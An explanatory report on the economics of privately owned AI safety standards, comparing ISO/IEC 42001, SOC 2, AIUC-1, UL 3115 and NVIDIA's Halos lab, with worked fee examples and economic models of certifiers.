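# Incentive effects when a private firm owns the dominant AI safety standard

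## Standards, marks and the ways a company can own them

A safety standard is a written set of requirements that a product or an organisation must meet to count as safe. Such standards cover electrical appliances, lifts, food handling and data security, and in the last few years have begun to cover artificial intelligence. Few buyers can check a product against a standard themselves, so they rely on a certifier, a body that tests the product and grants a certificate if it passes. The seller can then show a certification mark, a legally protected sign that the product met the standard.

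The standard owner is whoever controls the text of a standard, its mark and the right to change either. It may be a government, an international committee, a charity or a company with shareholders. Two company-owned AI standards on the market in 2026 are AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and UL 3115, from the testing firm UL Solutions. Ownership matters little while buyers are free to ignore the mark. It matters more once a standard is dominant, meaning that most buyers, insurers or authorities expect it and sellers cannot easily do without it. The owner can then raise the price, relax or tighten the requirements and choose who may test. Sellers who dislike the new terms may face lock-in, where a seller that leaves on its own loses more than it gains. Whether a company that owns a dominant standard would make AI products safer depends heavily on how it earns its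 money, which in turn depends on which jobs it does.

### Who writes, tests, grants and accredits

Certification requires writing a standard, testing against it, and deciding whether to grant the certificate and the mark. Certifiers and auditors should also be accredited, which means that a body, normally a separate one, has approved them as competent and impartial. A single company can do all four jobs, but they are mostly separate under the main international standard for AI.

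That standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). National standards bodies take part in the joint committee that wrote it. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, risk assessments, assigned duties and reviews by which an organisation runs its AI work. ISO sells the 51-page text for 225 Swiss francs (ISO, 2023). ISO's *How to become a certification body* explains that independent and largely private certifiers audit organisations against the text and issue certificates under their own names and logos. National accreditors, such as ANAB in the United States, UKAS in Britain and NABCB in India, check the certifiers. But ISO notes that accreditation is not compulsory, so a certifier can sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without it.

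Since July 2025, a companion text, ISO/IEC 42006, has set special rules for these certifiers. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, an older rulebook for certifiers of every kind of management system. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist for certifiers seeking accreditation, sets the two side by side, and many of the impartiality clauses concern money. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, or carry out their internal audits, even under another name. It may not subcontract the certification work or certify its own wholly owned subsidiary. It has to consider whether commissions for referring new clients threaten its impartiality, and it needs insurance, or something equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover.

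These clauses bind the certifier but not the standard's author. Under ISO's arrangement, the author hardly needs such limits, because ISO earns no certification fees. A company that both writes a standard and certifies against it does earn those fees, and it could obey every clause while rewriting the requirements to suit its best clients.

Even under ISO's division of labour, a body that helps write the rules can also sell certification. BSI, the UK's national standards body, reports that it convened the British experts who contributed to ISO/IEC 42006 (BSI, 2025). It also sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification, for which it reports accreditation from ANAB, UKAS and the Dutch accreditor RvA (BSI, 2026). BSI therefore helped write the rules for its own line of business, but it cannot change them alone because other countries' bodies sit on the same committee.

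SOC 2 is a report on how well a service company, such as a cloud provider, protects its customers' data. It is not specific to AI. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes and owns the professional standards for the examination, and it owns the SOC 2 trademark. Certified public accountants (CPAs) examine the company and sign the report, which gives their opinion on its controls and is not, strictly speaking, a certification. State accountancy boards can discipline CPAs, and CPAs inspect one another's work in a peer-review programme that the AICPA oversees. These two checks take the place of an accreditor. The AICPA therefore supervises much of the checking, while its members collect the fees.

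### What there is to own

"Owning a standard" can refer to at least five kinds of property, and one company need not hold them all.

Copyright in a standard's text lets the owner charge for copies and control revisions. ISO and IEC, for example, forbid reproducing ISO/IEC 42006 without written permission.

Owning the trademark in a mark lets a company control who may claim to have passed, within the limits that trademark law sets for certification marks. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the marks belong to the certifiers. According to NABCB's checklist, each certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, and clients may not put the certifier's mark on a product or its packaging. The maker of an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) can therefore advertise a certified management system but cannot present the agent itself as certified. This leaves the market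 for certifying agents themselves to the owners of product marks.

A standard-essential patent covers a method that anyone following a given standard must use. Its holder can collect licence fees even if someone else owns the standard's text. ISO and IEC had received no notice of such a patent for ISO/IEC 42006 when they published it, according to its foreword (ISO, 2025).

For AI products, the test suite may be worth more than the text of the standard. The suite consists of the prompts, simulated tasks and scoring programs used to decide whether a system meets a requirement such as "the agent must resist manipulation". If the owner keeps the suite secret, developers will find it harder to train their systems to the test, but outsiders will also find it harder to repeat the result.

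The right to accredit certifiers can also be property, and its owner can earn income from the certificates they sell. Several accreditors compete for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers; BSI, for example, holds three accreditations. SA8000, a standard for working conditions, has one official accreditor, Social Accountability Accreditation Services (SAAS), and only the certifiers it approves may issue SA8000 certificates. SAAS charges a certifier $10,000 to apply in 2026 and $1,500 per auditor per day for assessments. It then collects a royalty of $44 a quarter on each active single-site certificate, with a minimum of $1,250 a quarter.

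### Three kinds of company, and the alternatives

Some standard owners are developers that sell certified products themselves. NVIDIA, which makes chips and software for self-driving cars and robots, runs a laboratory that evaluates its partners' products for "Halos Certified" status, named after NVIDIA's own safety system. According to NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI*, the laboratory reviews how those products integrate with Halos components, and its certificates are meant to support final certification by outside agencies. ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026) records that ANAB accredited the laboratory as an inspection body in June 2026. A developer in this position has reason to be careful, because it loses sales and reputation if certified machines hurt people. But it also gains if the requirements favour its own components, and accrediting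 the laboratory does little to change that. BSI says that AI developers already provide many of the AI assurance services in Britain. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in that market in 2024 and found that independent third parties were a relatively small part of it.

A firm that sells only certification has no product of its own to favour. Its income comes from fees, so it wants many clients, but it also needs buyers to trust the mark, or no client would pay for it. Turning applicants away helps maintain that trust but reduces the firm's income. How a firm settles this conflict depends on how quickly buyers notice when undeserving products receive the mark.

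The owner's incentives also change if it sells insurance or advice, and the two have opposite effects. An insurer that covers the products it certifies pays out when they fail, so a lax certificate costs it money, at least for the kinds of harm its policies cover. An adviser earns money by helping clients pass, so it profits from requirements that are hard to understand and is reluctant to fail a client that followed its advice. ISO/IEC 42006 bans certifiers from also advising for this reason, but a company that writes its own scheme can leave out the ban.

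A consortium spreads ownership over several companies, often competitors. No member can tailor the standard to its own products without the others' consent, though they may all be happy with requirements they already meet. A nonprofit has no shareholders, but it still has to pay salaries. Social Accountability International, the nonprofit behind SA8000, collects the royalty described above from certifiers. A government can make a standard compulsory and fund the work from taxes, but it may still charge per certificate. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Accreditation of Management Systems Certification Bodies Fee Schedule* (2018) includes a levy of S$75 a year on each accredited certificate. Public and nonprofit owners can therefore also earn more as the number of certificates rises. Private ownership adds investors who are entitled to the surplus and can replace managers who earn too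 little.

### The payments behind one certificate

Tessel, an invented company with twenty employees in Singapore, sells an AI agent that handles refunds for online shops. A large retailer wants to see an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before it signs a contract. Tessel buys the standard and hires a consultant to help write its policies and run an internal audit, because the certifier is not allowed to do either. Tessel then applies to a certifier and has to disclose who advised it.

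The certifier asks whether any records, source code or data are off limits. If it cannot audit Tessel properly without them, the audit has to wait until Tessel grants access. The certifier then audits Tessel in two stages, and staff who took no part in the audit decide whether to grant the certificate. The certificate runs for three years, with a surveillance audit in each of the first two years and a full recertification audit before it expires. In the table, the accreditor's charges follow Singapore's 2018 schedule, and the fees marked with an asterisk are invented.

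| Who pays | Who receives | For what | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessel | ISO | Copy of ISO/IEC 42001 | CHF 225 |
| Tessel | Consultant | Policies and internal audit | S$30,000* |
| Tessel | Certifier | Two-stage initial audit | S$25,000* |
| Tessel | Certifier | Two surveillance audits | S$20,000* |
| Certifier | ISO | Copy of ISO/IEC 42006 | CHF 159 |
| Certifier | Insurer | Liability cover | Rises with clients' turnover |
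| Certifier | Accreditor | Application and annual fee | S$1,000, then S$2,000 a year |
| Certifier | Accreditor | Assessment of the certifier | S$1,000 per assessor per day |
| Certifier | Accreditor | Levy on Tessel's certificate | S$75 a year |

The retailer wanted the audit but doesn't pay for it directly. Tessel, the company being audited, chose the certifier and pays its bills, an arrangement called issuer-pays. If the certifier refuses the certificate, it keeps the S$25,000 for work already done but loses S$20,000 in surveillance fees and the renewal after that, and other applicants may hear that it is strict. The accreditor would lose S$75 a year, too little to sway it over any single client, which is a large part of why a separate accreditor is useful.

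If the buyer paid for testing, the retailer would commission the test, and the tester would have no reason to please Tessel. But other retailers could then use the result for free, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. A retailer in a hurry to install the agent might also prefer a quick pass to a thorough test.

A standard owner can also charge a per-unit royalty, a small sum for every device, licence or completed task sold under its mark. If Tessel sells S$5 million of its agent a year and the owner takes one percent, the owner receives S$50,000 a year, which is more than the certifier earns from Tessel in three years. The owner then loses a lot of royalty income if it withdraws the mark from a bestseller, or if a scandal drives buyers away from every product that carries the mark.

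Payments can also undo a formal separation of jobs. Some vendors of software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 now sell a package that includes the accountant's examination. The accountant still signs the report, but the vendor brings in the clients and sets the fee and sometimes the deadline. Under the AICPA's ethics guidance, as described in the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, an accountant's independence may be impaired if a third party effectively controls the fee.

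### Strictness, honesty and adoption

Whether a mark improves safety depends on how strict its requirements are, how honestly certifiers apply them, and who adopts the standard. A mark can fail on any of these, so evidence about company ownership has to cover all three.

A standard's strictness depends on its text and its tests. ISO/IEC 42001 is loose by design. A Canadian accreditation pilot found it "intentionally general" and concluded that riskier uses need added, testable criteria (IAF, 2025). Manimbo (2026), who works for a firm that certifies against the standard, writes in *Understanding ISO 42001* that it neither regulates AI systems' outputs nor mandates particular techniques. An honest auditor could therefore certify a well-run company whose AI agent still makes dangerous mistakes.

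Assessors can be dishonest under a strictly worded standard as well as a loosely worded one. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, one SOC 2 examiner complains that mass-produced reports are "all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it". He works for a competitor of the high-volume firms, so his complaint alone is weak evidence, but the AICPA saw enough risk to act. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, reviewers who see warning signs may now compare several of a firm's reports, often about five, and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests.

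Adoption determines how many products the other two affect. BSI, which sells certification, reports that 26 percent of organisations are taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001, which is a much weaker commitment than holding a certificate. Which organisations adopt a standard also matters. If careful companies adopt it because they can easily meet it, certified products will look safer than the rest even if the standard changed nothing.

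A looser standard can reduce total harm more than a strict one, because the reduction also depends on how honestly certifiers apply the standard and how many companies adopt it. Suppose 100 makers of AI agents each cause the same amount of harm. A strict standard halves the harm from a maker that complies, certifiers apply it honestly in 80 percent of cases, and 30 makers adopt it. Total harm falls by 12 percent (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3). A milder standard cuts a complying maker's harm by only a fifth, but 90 makers adopt it. If certifiers are just as honest, total harm falls by 14.4 percent. On these numbers, a company that relaxes its standard to win clients could do some good. But if honesty under the milder standard drops to 60 percent, total harm falls by only 10.8 percent, less than under the strict standard.

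## Company-owned AI safety marks on the market in 2026

AIUC-1 is the most developed of the AI safety marks owned by a single company. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched it in July 2025 as a mark for AI agents themselves, which ISO/IEC 42001 certificates do not cover. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reported that Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, led the company's $15 million first funding round. The founders' previous employers include Anthropic, McKinsey and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, an entry in Preqin's database of private investments, values the company at about $57 million after that round and lists its legal name as Caliber Labs, PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is an American company owned by shareholders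 who expect a return, but its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

### What AIUC-1 requires

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser counts more than 50 controls, which AIUC sorts into six domains. Data and privacy controls limit what an agent may read, keep and reveal. Security controls deal with attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read. Safety controls aim to stop harmful outputs and actions, partly by sending risky decisions to a human. Reliability covers invented facts and inconsistent answers, and accountability covers permissions and records of who did what. The society domain covers wider harms, such as biased decisions or help with cyberattacks.

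*Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview with AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, explains how an audit treats each risk. The podcast's host is an investor in AIUC. AIUC starts from a database of real incidents, such as an Air Canada chatbot inventing a refund policy. To prevent a repeat, a developer might need a filter that checks the agent's answers against source documents. Reviewers look for the filter in the developer's code or policies. Testers then try to make the agent invent a refund policy anyway, because the filter may not work.

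An agent faces hundreds or thousands of these attempts. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* reports more than 5,000 simulations, while KPMG (2026) reported more than 900 tests on its own agent, aIQ Capture. The larger number is less impressive than it looks because it includes many variants of the same attack, as Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) points out. What matters, it says, is whether the scenarios fit the agent's own tools and permissions. Mindgard sells security testing for AI systems, so it has an interest in the subject, but no obvious reason to downplay the number.

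A first certification takes roughly four to ten weeks, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide by Fin, which is itself certified. The certificate lasts 12 months, and the agent must pass through technical testing at least every three months to keep it. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter. Its January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added a block of controls for voice agents, according to Mindgard. A committee of national standards bodies would struggle to revise a standard that quickly, and frequent revision is an advantage when agents change every few months. However, AIUC could also use these quarterly revisions to loosen its requirements.

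Mindgard found no published procedure for what happens when an agent fails a retest, including how long the developer has to fix the problem. Zeltser adds that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer has to ask separately for the latest quarterly results.

The strictness of the requirements is harder to judge. Kvist said that the standard often requires disclosure rather than a minimum level of performance, because a hospital and a retailer can accept different risks. That makes sense for a buyer who reads the whole audit report, but the mark alone is less informative because two certified agents may have performed quite differently. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy the requirement in parts of the safety and society domains. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* likewise describes society controls that a developer can meet by documenting its guardrails.

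When the host asked how AIUC decides that it has tested enough, Kvist said the market ultimately guides this, through the assurance buyers want and what they will pay for. For societal harms, which individual buyers may not care much about, AIUC made what he called judgment calls about "what will best serve adoption". It included some of those harms, reasoning that one disaster could chill the whole industry. But a standard owner that sets requirements by their effect on adoption would probably leave out a costly safeguard if the harm it prevents falls on people who are not customers and gets no news coverage.

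### One company in most of the roles

AIUC holds several jobs that ISO/IEC 42001 gives to separate organisations. The table sets the two schemes side by side.

| Job | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the requirements | Committee of national standards bodies | AIUC, with advice from a consortium |
| Helping clients fix gaps | Consultants, never the certifier | AIUC |
| Attacking the agent to test it | Not part of the scheme | AIUC |
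| Reviewing policies and records | Certifier | Auditor that AIUC has approved |
| Issuing the certificate | Certifier | AIUC |
| Accrediting the auditors | National accreditors, where the certifier seeks it | AIUC |
| Arranging insurance | Not part of the scheme | AIUC, with insurers that pay the claims |

The consortium gives outsiders some say in what the standard requires. According to KPMG, it had more than 250 security leaders from large companies by August 2026. Many work for companies that buy AI agents, which have good reason to want demanding tests. Sellers also contribute. Kvist named Ada, Intercom and Cognition, which all build agents, among the early technical contributors, and KPMG joined the consortium when it announced its own certificate. Co-founder Rajiv Dattani said certified companies tell AIUC about safeguards that work well for them, which AIUC can then write into the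 standard. This is a sensible way to learn what works, but it could also turn one seller's existing practice into a requirement for its rivals.

The approved auditors do only part of the assessment. Schellman, a cybersecurity auditing firm and the first auditor AIUC accredited, collects evidence and writes the report, while AIUC runs the technical evaluations and issues the certificate (Schellman 2026). BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes a similar split, in which BSI audits the operational controls. An auditor that wanted to be stricter than AIUC could examine a client's documents more closely, but it would not control the test attacks on the agent or the final decision on certification.

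AIUC also helps its clients pass. According to Schellman, AIUC's own team assesses where a client falls short and works with it on the gaps before certification. Dattani said that one early client had only two or three employees, so AIUC worked closely with them to put the required safeguards in place. Small companies probably need this help, and it may well make their agents safer, but ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certifiers to give help of this kind.

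### What AIUC earns, and who pays the claims

AIUC-1 follows an issuer-pays model, in which developers pay AIUC a yearly fee of five or six figures, depending on the product's size and risk. Unlike ISO, which charges for the text of its standards, AIUC publishes its standard free on a public website. Its income from AIUC-1 depends on how many developers buy and renew certificates.

The second source of income is insurance. A certified developer can buy a policy that pays out if its agent causes certain losses, for example by leaking customers' data or misquoting tax information. AIUC said in its launch statement that the price and availability of cover depend directly on audit results, so safer systems get better terms (Insurance Journal, 2025).

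Insurers, not AIUC, carry the risk on those policies and pay the claims. Dattani told the podcast that AIUC would become a managing general agent, a firm that designs policies, sets prices and accepts clients on behalf of insurers. Mindgard names Beazley as one of the insurers and describes AIUC's income as a commission on premiums, possibly with a further commission that is higher when losses are lower. Dattani was more definite that AIUC's pay would depend on the insurers' profit. If losses are large, he said, "we don't get paid, or we get paid much less".

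AIUC can lose income when an agent it certified causes harm, but it does not risk its own capital as an insurer would.

### The critics, and the founders' reply

Zeltser and Mindgard both report that Zack Korman, a security researcher, has argued that this combination of roles creates a conflict of interest at every step. The company can write easier requirements for paying clients and test the agent leniently, and it also profits from the insurance that its certificate makes possible. In Mindgard's article, Mike Kim, who runs an AI governance consultancy, makes the milder point that buyers should understand before they commit that the certifier and insurer are the same entity.

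Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has followed such certificates for years, agrees about the chain of incentives and adds two practical problems, the first of which is scope. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the developer decides what counts as one, which agent to submit, and which tools and data flows to include. Tessel, the invented company whose agent handles refunds, could submit a version that drafts refunds for a human to approve, then sell a version that pays customers directly. The certificate would be accurate, but buyers would learn very little from it about the product that can lose a shop's money. Zeltser advises buyers to check which model versions, tools and data the audit covered, and to distrust a vague scope.

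He also worries that developers choose their own auditors, who compete for repeat business. He points to SOC 2, where promises of fast and easy reports have damaged trust. AIUC has a partial answer. According to the notes for *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with Dattani and an auditor from Schellman, nobody can turn the testing into a cheap commodity, because an agent either passes thousands of attacks or it doesn't. Since AIUC runs the attacks itself, Tessel can't find a more lenient tester by changing auditors, though it could still look for an auditor who reads documents less carefully. Concentrating the tests in one company also only helps if that company is strict, so Korman's objection still applies.

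Zeltser compared the arrangement to credit ratings, where companies paid the agencies that rated them. Kvist replied that a rating agency such as Moody's risked only its reputation, while AIUC also has money at stake in the insurance. If losses are heavy, he added, insurers will refuse to work with AIUC and it will go out of business. Dattani also argued that insurers have no interest in requirements so heavy that nobody buys a policy, because they want premiums to grow.

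How much this restrains AIUC depends on the size of each payment. Suppose Tessel pays $60,000 a year for certification and $40,000 for a policy, and AIUC keeps $6,000 of the premium as a fixed commission. AIUC then earns $66,000 a year from Tessel before any share of profit. Suppose also that AIUC has 50 clients like this and earns another $4,000 on each policy in years when the insurers make money, or $200,000 in all. One very large claim could wipe out that $200,000. Even so, ignoring the cost of the work, AIUC could expect to gain financially by certifying Tessel despite doubts about it, unless doing so raised the chance of such a claim by more than 33 percentage points (66,000 ÷ 200,000).

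The result changes a lot if, as Kvist predicts, insurers would abandon AIUC after the claim and its whole business would collapse. AIUC would then lose a year's income of $3.5 million from its 50 clients, and a rise of only about 2 percentage points would be enough to make it refuse Tessel. On these invented figures, the founders' argument seems to depend much more on insurers' willingness to abandon AIUC than on the commission. Evidence from other industries could help show whether insurers do this in practice.

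The argument also applies only to insured agents. Mindgard describes the policy as something companies may buy after certification, so a developer can get the certificate without the insurance. Dattani thought that low-risk products, such as software that produces advertising, might never need cover. When an agent is certified but uninsured, AIUC collects the certification fee and has no insurance commission to lose if the agent does harm. Its reputation would still suffer, but that was also true of Moody's. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, announced the first AIUC-1-backed policy in February 2026. Coverager reported that the cover came from "leading insurers" but did not name them.

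### UL 3115 and its document reviews

UL Solutions, the testing company that grew out of Underwriters Laboratories, has no insurance arm attached to its AI mark. On 31 October 2025 it published UL 3115, an Outline of Investigation for the safety of AI-based products. According to the security trade magazine SDM, such an outline is a set of safety criteria that UL develops itself. This one is for innovations that established standards do not yet cover, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *UL Solutions Unveils New Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products*.

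A committee of manufacturers, buyers, regulators and other interested parties drafts a consensus standard, answers objections and votes on it. The process often takes years, and large manufacturers can dominate it, but no single company can decide the result. By contrast, UL Solutions can publish an outline as soon as its own experts are satisfied and start certifying products immediately. UL 3115 is numbered in the same way as UL's consensus standards, so a buyer could easily mistake it for one.

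UL Solutions says that UL 3115 covers robustness, reliability, transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness, safety, security and freedom from bias. But in an interview that the company published, its scientist Robert Slone said that it currently carries out the assessment entirely through document review and that "physical testing is not taking place". Customers submit documents that show how they built the system, and UL Solutions checks them against the criteria. The company also stresses continued monitoring and recertification, since an AI system may change after it goes on sale.

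The early certificates, from March 2026, covered software that runs buildings and energy systems. One went to Qcells for a control component that manages energy use in data centres. UL Solutions describes the result as evidence about governance, transparency and oversight. Another went to Omniconn, whose platform manages energy loads in buildings, coordinates fire and life-safety signals and starts automated operating procedures. A document review can establish that Omniconn has assigned responsibility for those functions and kept records of its own tests, but not how the software would behave if smoke detectors on four floors went off together.

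That may be a reasonable first step for a new service, and UL Solutions is open about it. But UL's reputation comes largely from laboratories that overheat, overload and set fire to products, so buyers who see its name on an AI product may assume it has been through similar testing. A company with a trusted mark can sell a lighter examination under it for some time before buyers notice the difference. AIUC has no such reputation, and its attacks on live agents are, at least in theory, a more direct test than anything in the UL 3115 service so far.

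### Nvidia's inspection laboratory

Kvist argued for independent bodies, telling Fortune that "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing". NVIDIA's Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab is closer to a carmaker running its own crash tests. NVIDIA says inspectors check its partners' designs and documents against its own safety manuals and integration requirements, as well as outside standards.

NVIDIA inspects systems built on its own products against rules it partly wrote. Suppliers often need to do this. NVIDIA knows better than anyone how its chips and software can fail when a robot maker integrates them badly, and a check that catches such mistakes is useful whoever performs it. Novanta, a maker of motion-control and sensing parts, joined the laboratory to validate its parts against the safety requirements of NVIDIA platforms. Its stated aim was to make the parts easier for robot makers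 to adopt.

The laboratory has more outside supervision than AIUC's testing does, because ANAB accredits it under ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies. A year before the June 2026 announcement, ANAB had already widened the laboratory's scope to include standards for industrial, robotic and agricultural technology (ANAB, 2025). NVIDIA also leaves final certification to others. GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Halos for Robotics to improve robot AI compute and safety* lists TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD, UL Solutions, exida, SGS and CertX as certifiers for which the laboratory prepares its partners.

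For now, "Halos Certified" mainly indicates that a product fits safely into NVIDIA's system, and a robot maker that uses another supplier's chips can go straight to TÜV. The risk is that outside certifiers gradually come to rely on the laboratory's inspections to save themselves work. Machines built on Halos would then reach the market faster than others, giving customers a reason to buy NVIDIA's chips that has little to do with whether they are safer.

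### How close these marks are to dominance

None of these three marks is dominant yet. UL 3115 has only a few public certificates, and Omniconn said a customer requirement was not its only reason for seeking one. NVIDIA's mark applies only to products in NVIDIA's system. AIUC-1 has the best chance of becoming dominant, and its position changed considerably during 2026.

Announcements name at least eight companies with certified agents, including ElevenLabs, Fin, Harvey, Cursor, Lovable and KPMG. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced its certificate in May, and Bramwell (2026), in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, reported one for the finance software company BlackLine in November. The actual total is probably higher, since companies need not announce a certificate. Even so, the announcements suggest that the market is at an early stage. Fieldguide described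 itself as the first certified AI platform for audit and advisory work, KPMG as the first of the Big Four accounting firms, and BlackLine as the first platform for financial operations. If buyers already expected the mark, these companies' main rivals would have had to get it too.

There are also few auditors. Schellman received the first accreditation in February 2026. BSI now offers the operational audit, and the accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced in November that it had moved from provisional to full accreditation. More auditors would let AIUC certify more clients, and each new auditor has a reason to recommend the mark because it sells the audit. BSI and Sensiba can sell it alongside ISO/IEC 42001. The two standards share some controls, so a client that holds one certificate has already done part of the work for the other.

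AIUC has been placing its mark where buyers already look. Since June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit that helped develop AIUC-1, has let companies display the mark in its public registry of cloud and AI providers. In July Drata announced that its compliance software would support AIUC-1 (*New Framework Support*, 2026). Fieldguide, which holds an AIUC-1 certificate, also sells audit firms a platform that supports AIUC-1 audits. These endorsements show growing commercial support, but several of the organisations that vouch for the mark would gain from its spread, so their endorsements are weak evidence of quality.

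AIUC's most important step was its agreement with the AICPA, which owns SOC 2. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (19 October 2026) reported that AIUC and the AICPA had launched a joint offering, which they call the first comprehensive and independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as combining SOC 2 and AIUC-1 for AI agents.

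Many corporate buyers already ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, and accountants could offer existing clients the version combined with AIUC-1. If buyers begin to ask for that version whenever the software includes an agent, AIUC-1 could spread without each buyer having to evaluate it. A developer that wanted to use a rival standard would then need to persuade every customer to change a procurement form. In early December 2026, the combined version had been available for less than two months, too short a time to know whether buyers are responding this way.

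Several constraints still limit AIUC-1's influence. Drata calls it voluntary, and Mindgard notes that no law or regulator requires it. Mindgard also expects competitors, most likely from the US standards agency NIST, whose name would carry weight with federal agencies, or from ISO, which is slower but better known abroad. The software site arc42's *AIUC-1* cautions that the standard is one small company's commercial initiative. Developers sign up for a year at a time and can then leave. This makes AIUC's present position fairly weak, and it probably has more to gain from looking strict now than it would once customers had no alternative.

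### Test results and actual harm

The closest evidence to a measured safety benefit comes from Kvist, who said that some agents fail up to 25 percent of certain kinds of attack in the first round of testing. He said that when AIUC retests them after the developer adds filters and monitoring, the failure rate often falls by 90 percent, which would reduce a 25 percent rate to 2.5 percent. If these numbers are typical, the process finds faults that developers had missed and gets them fixed.

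But these are AIUC's own figures about its own service, and they describe attacks the developer has had a chance to prepare for. The podcast's host raised research in which human attackers got past every defence they faced once they could adapt to it. Kvist did not dispute this. He said there are no panaceas and that AIUC adds new attacks to its tests each quarter. KPMG disclosed how many tests its agent went through but not how many it failed, so an outsider cannot tell whether the agent was nearly perfect or barely passed.

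Standards, test counts and certificates cannot show whether certified systems cause less harm. Someone would have to compare how often certified agents leak data, make false statements and issue wrongful payments with how often uncertified agents do so when they perform the same work and come from equally careful developers. Insurers are the most likely source of such counts, but Dattani said they are not set up to collect data on AI losses and companies write off many small losses. Claims records would also omit uninsured agents.

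## Economic models of a certifier that sets its own terms

Nobody yet has figures that compare the harm from certified and uncertified AI agents, but economists have modeled what a certifier would do if it cared only about profit and could choose its own fees, tests and disclosures. Most of these models concern credit ratings, audits or consumer products. Their results follow from their assumptions, so their relevance to AI depends on how well those assumptions fit AI certification.

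Most of the models assume that a seller knows its product better than buyers do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this problem among AI developers, where responsible ones spend more on safety and less cautious ones can make similar claims for less money. Buyers who cannot tell the two apart pay both the same price, so the careful developer struggles to recover what it spent. A certifier that tested every product and published the results would solve the problem, but it might earn more under a different policy.

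### The profit in revealing very little

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a monopoly certifier that never lies. The certifier can measure a product's quality perfectly, and it announces its fee and what it will publish before any seller applies. Sellers know the quality of their own products. Buyers see whether a product was tested and anything the certifier publishes about it, and they pay what they expect the product to be worth.

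Suppose that AI agents from different makers vary in quality, measured by the price a fully informed buyer would pay, and that these prices are spread evenly from $0 to $100,000. Without a certifier, every agent sells for the average, $50,000.

A certifier that publishes exact scores earns the most by charging 25. Makers of agents that score above 50 then pay for certification and the rest do not. Buyers know this, so they pay 25 for an uncertified agent, the average for the lower half. A maker whose agent scores exactly 50 keeps 25 with or without certification. The certifier collects 25 from half the makers, which averages 12.5 across all makers, compared with 12 at a fee of 20 or 30. If buyers paid nothing for uncertified agents, the certifier could charge the top half 50 and average 25 across all makers.

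Now suppose the certifier gives every applicant the same certificate and charges just under 50. Everyone applies, so buyers pay the average of 50 for a certified agent. Buyers assume that any uncertified agent is the worst kind and offer nothing for it, so even the maker of the worst agent is willing to pay the fee. No maker goes uncertified, so nothing contradicts this assumption. The certifier earns nearly 50 per maker, and buyers learn nothing from the certificate. The makers, who each kept 50 before the certifier opened, now keep almost nothing.

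Lizzeri found that a monopolist certifier reveals only whether quality is above a minimal standard, which it sets just high enough to keep out products that nobody should buy. Suppose agents' value to buyers were spread evenly from −20 to 100, so that some agents would lose their buyers money. If the certifier passed every agent, it could earn at most 40 per maker. If it refuses the agents below zero, the average certified agent is worth 50, and it collects nearly 50 from five makers in six, or about 42 per maker overall. Refusing any agent above zero would reduce its income again. Profit therefore gives this certifier a reason to refuse agents that would leave buyers worse off, but no reason to distinguish a mediocre agent from an excellent one.

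Lizzeri showed that competition between certifiers may lead to full disclosure. In the example, a rival could charge 10 for an exact score, and the maker of a perfect agent would then keep 90 instead of almost nothing. Once the best makers had switched to the rival, the first certifier's certificate would be worth less to the rest.

The monopolist's incentive to withhold scores also depends on its charging everyone the same fee. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification*, prove that a certifier can earn just as much with full disclosure if its fee may depend on the result. In the example, it would publish every score, charge almost 90 for a score of 90 and almost 20 for a score of 20, and again collect nearly 50 on average. But such fees give a certifier a reason to inflate scores. New York's attorney general got the large credit rating agencies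 to agree to flat upfront fees in 2008 for roughly this reason. Pollrich and Strausz leave dishonesty out of their model, but they identify a drawback of flat fees, which is that the certifier then earns the most by publishing less. AIUC's fee varies with a product's size and risk, so with respect to test results it is closer to a flat fee.

Lizzeri's buyers are also risk neutral, which means they care only about the average outcome. Quesada and Peyrache point out in *Monopoly intermediary and information transmission* that a certifier cannot increase the total gains from trade when buyers are risk neutral. A hospital that fears a rare disaster would probably pay extra to know what it was getting, so a certifier whose clients sell to hospitals should earn more by revealing more.

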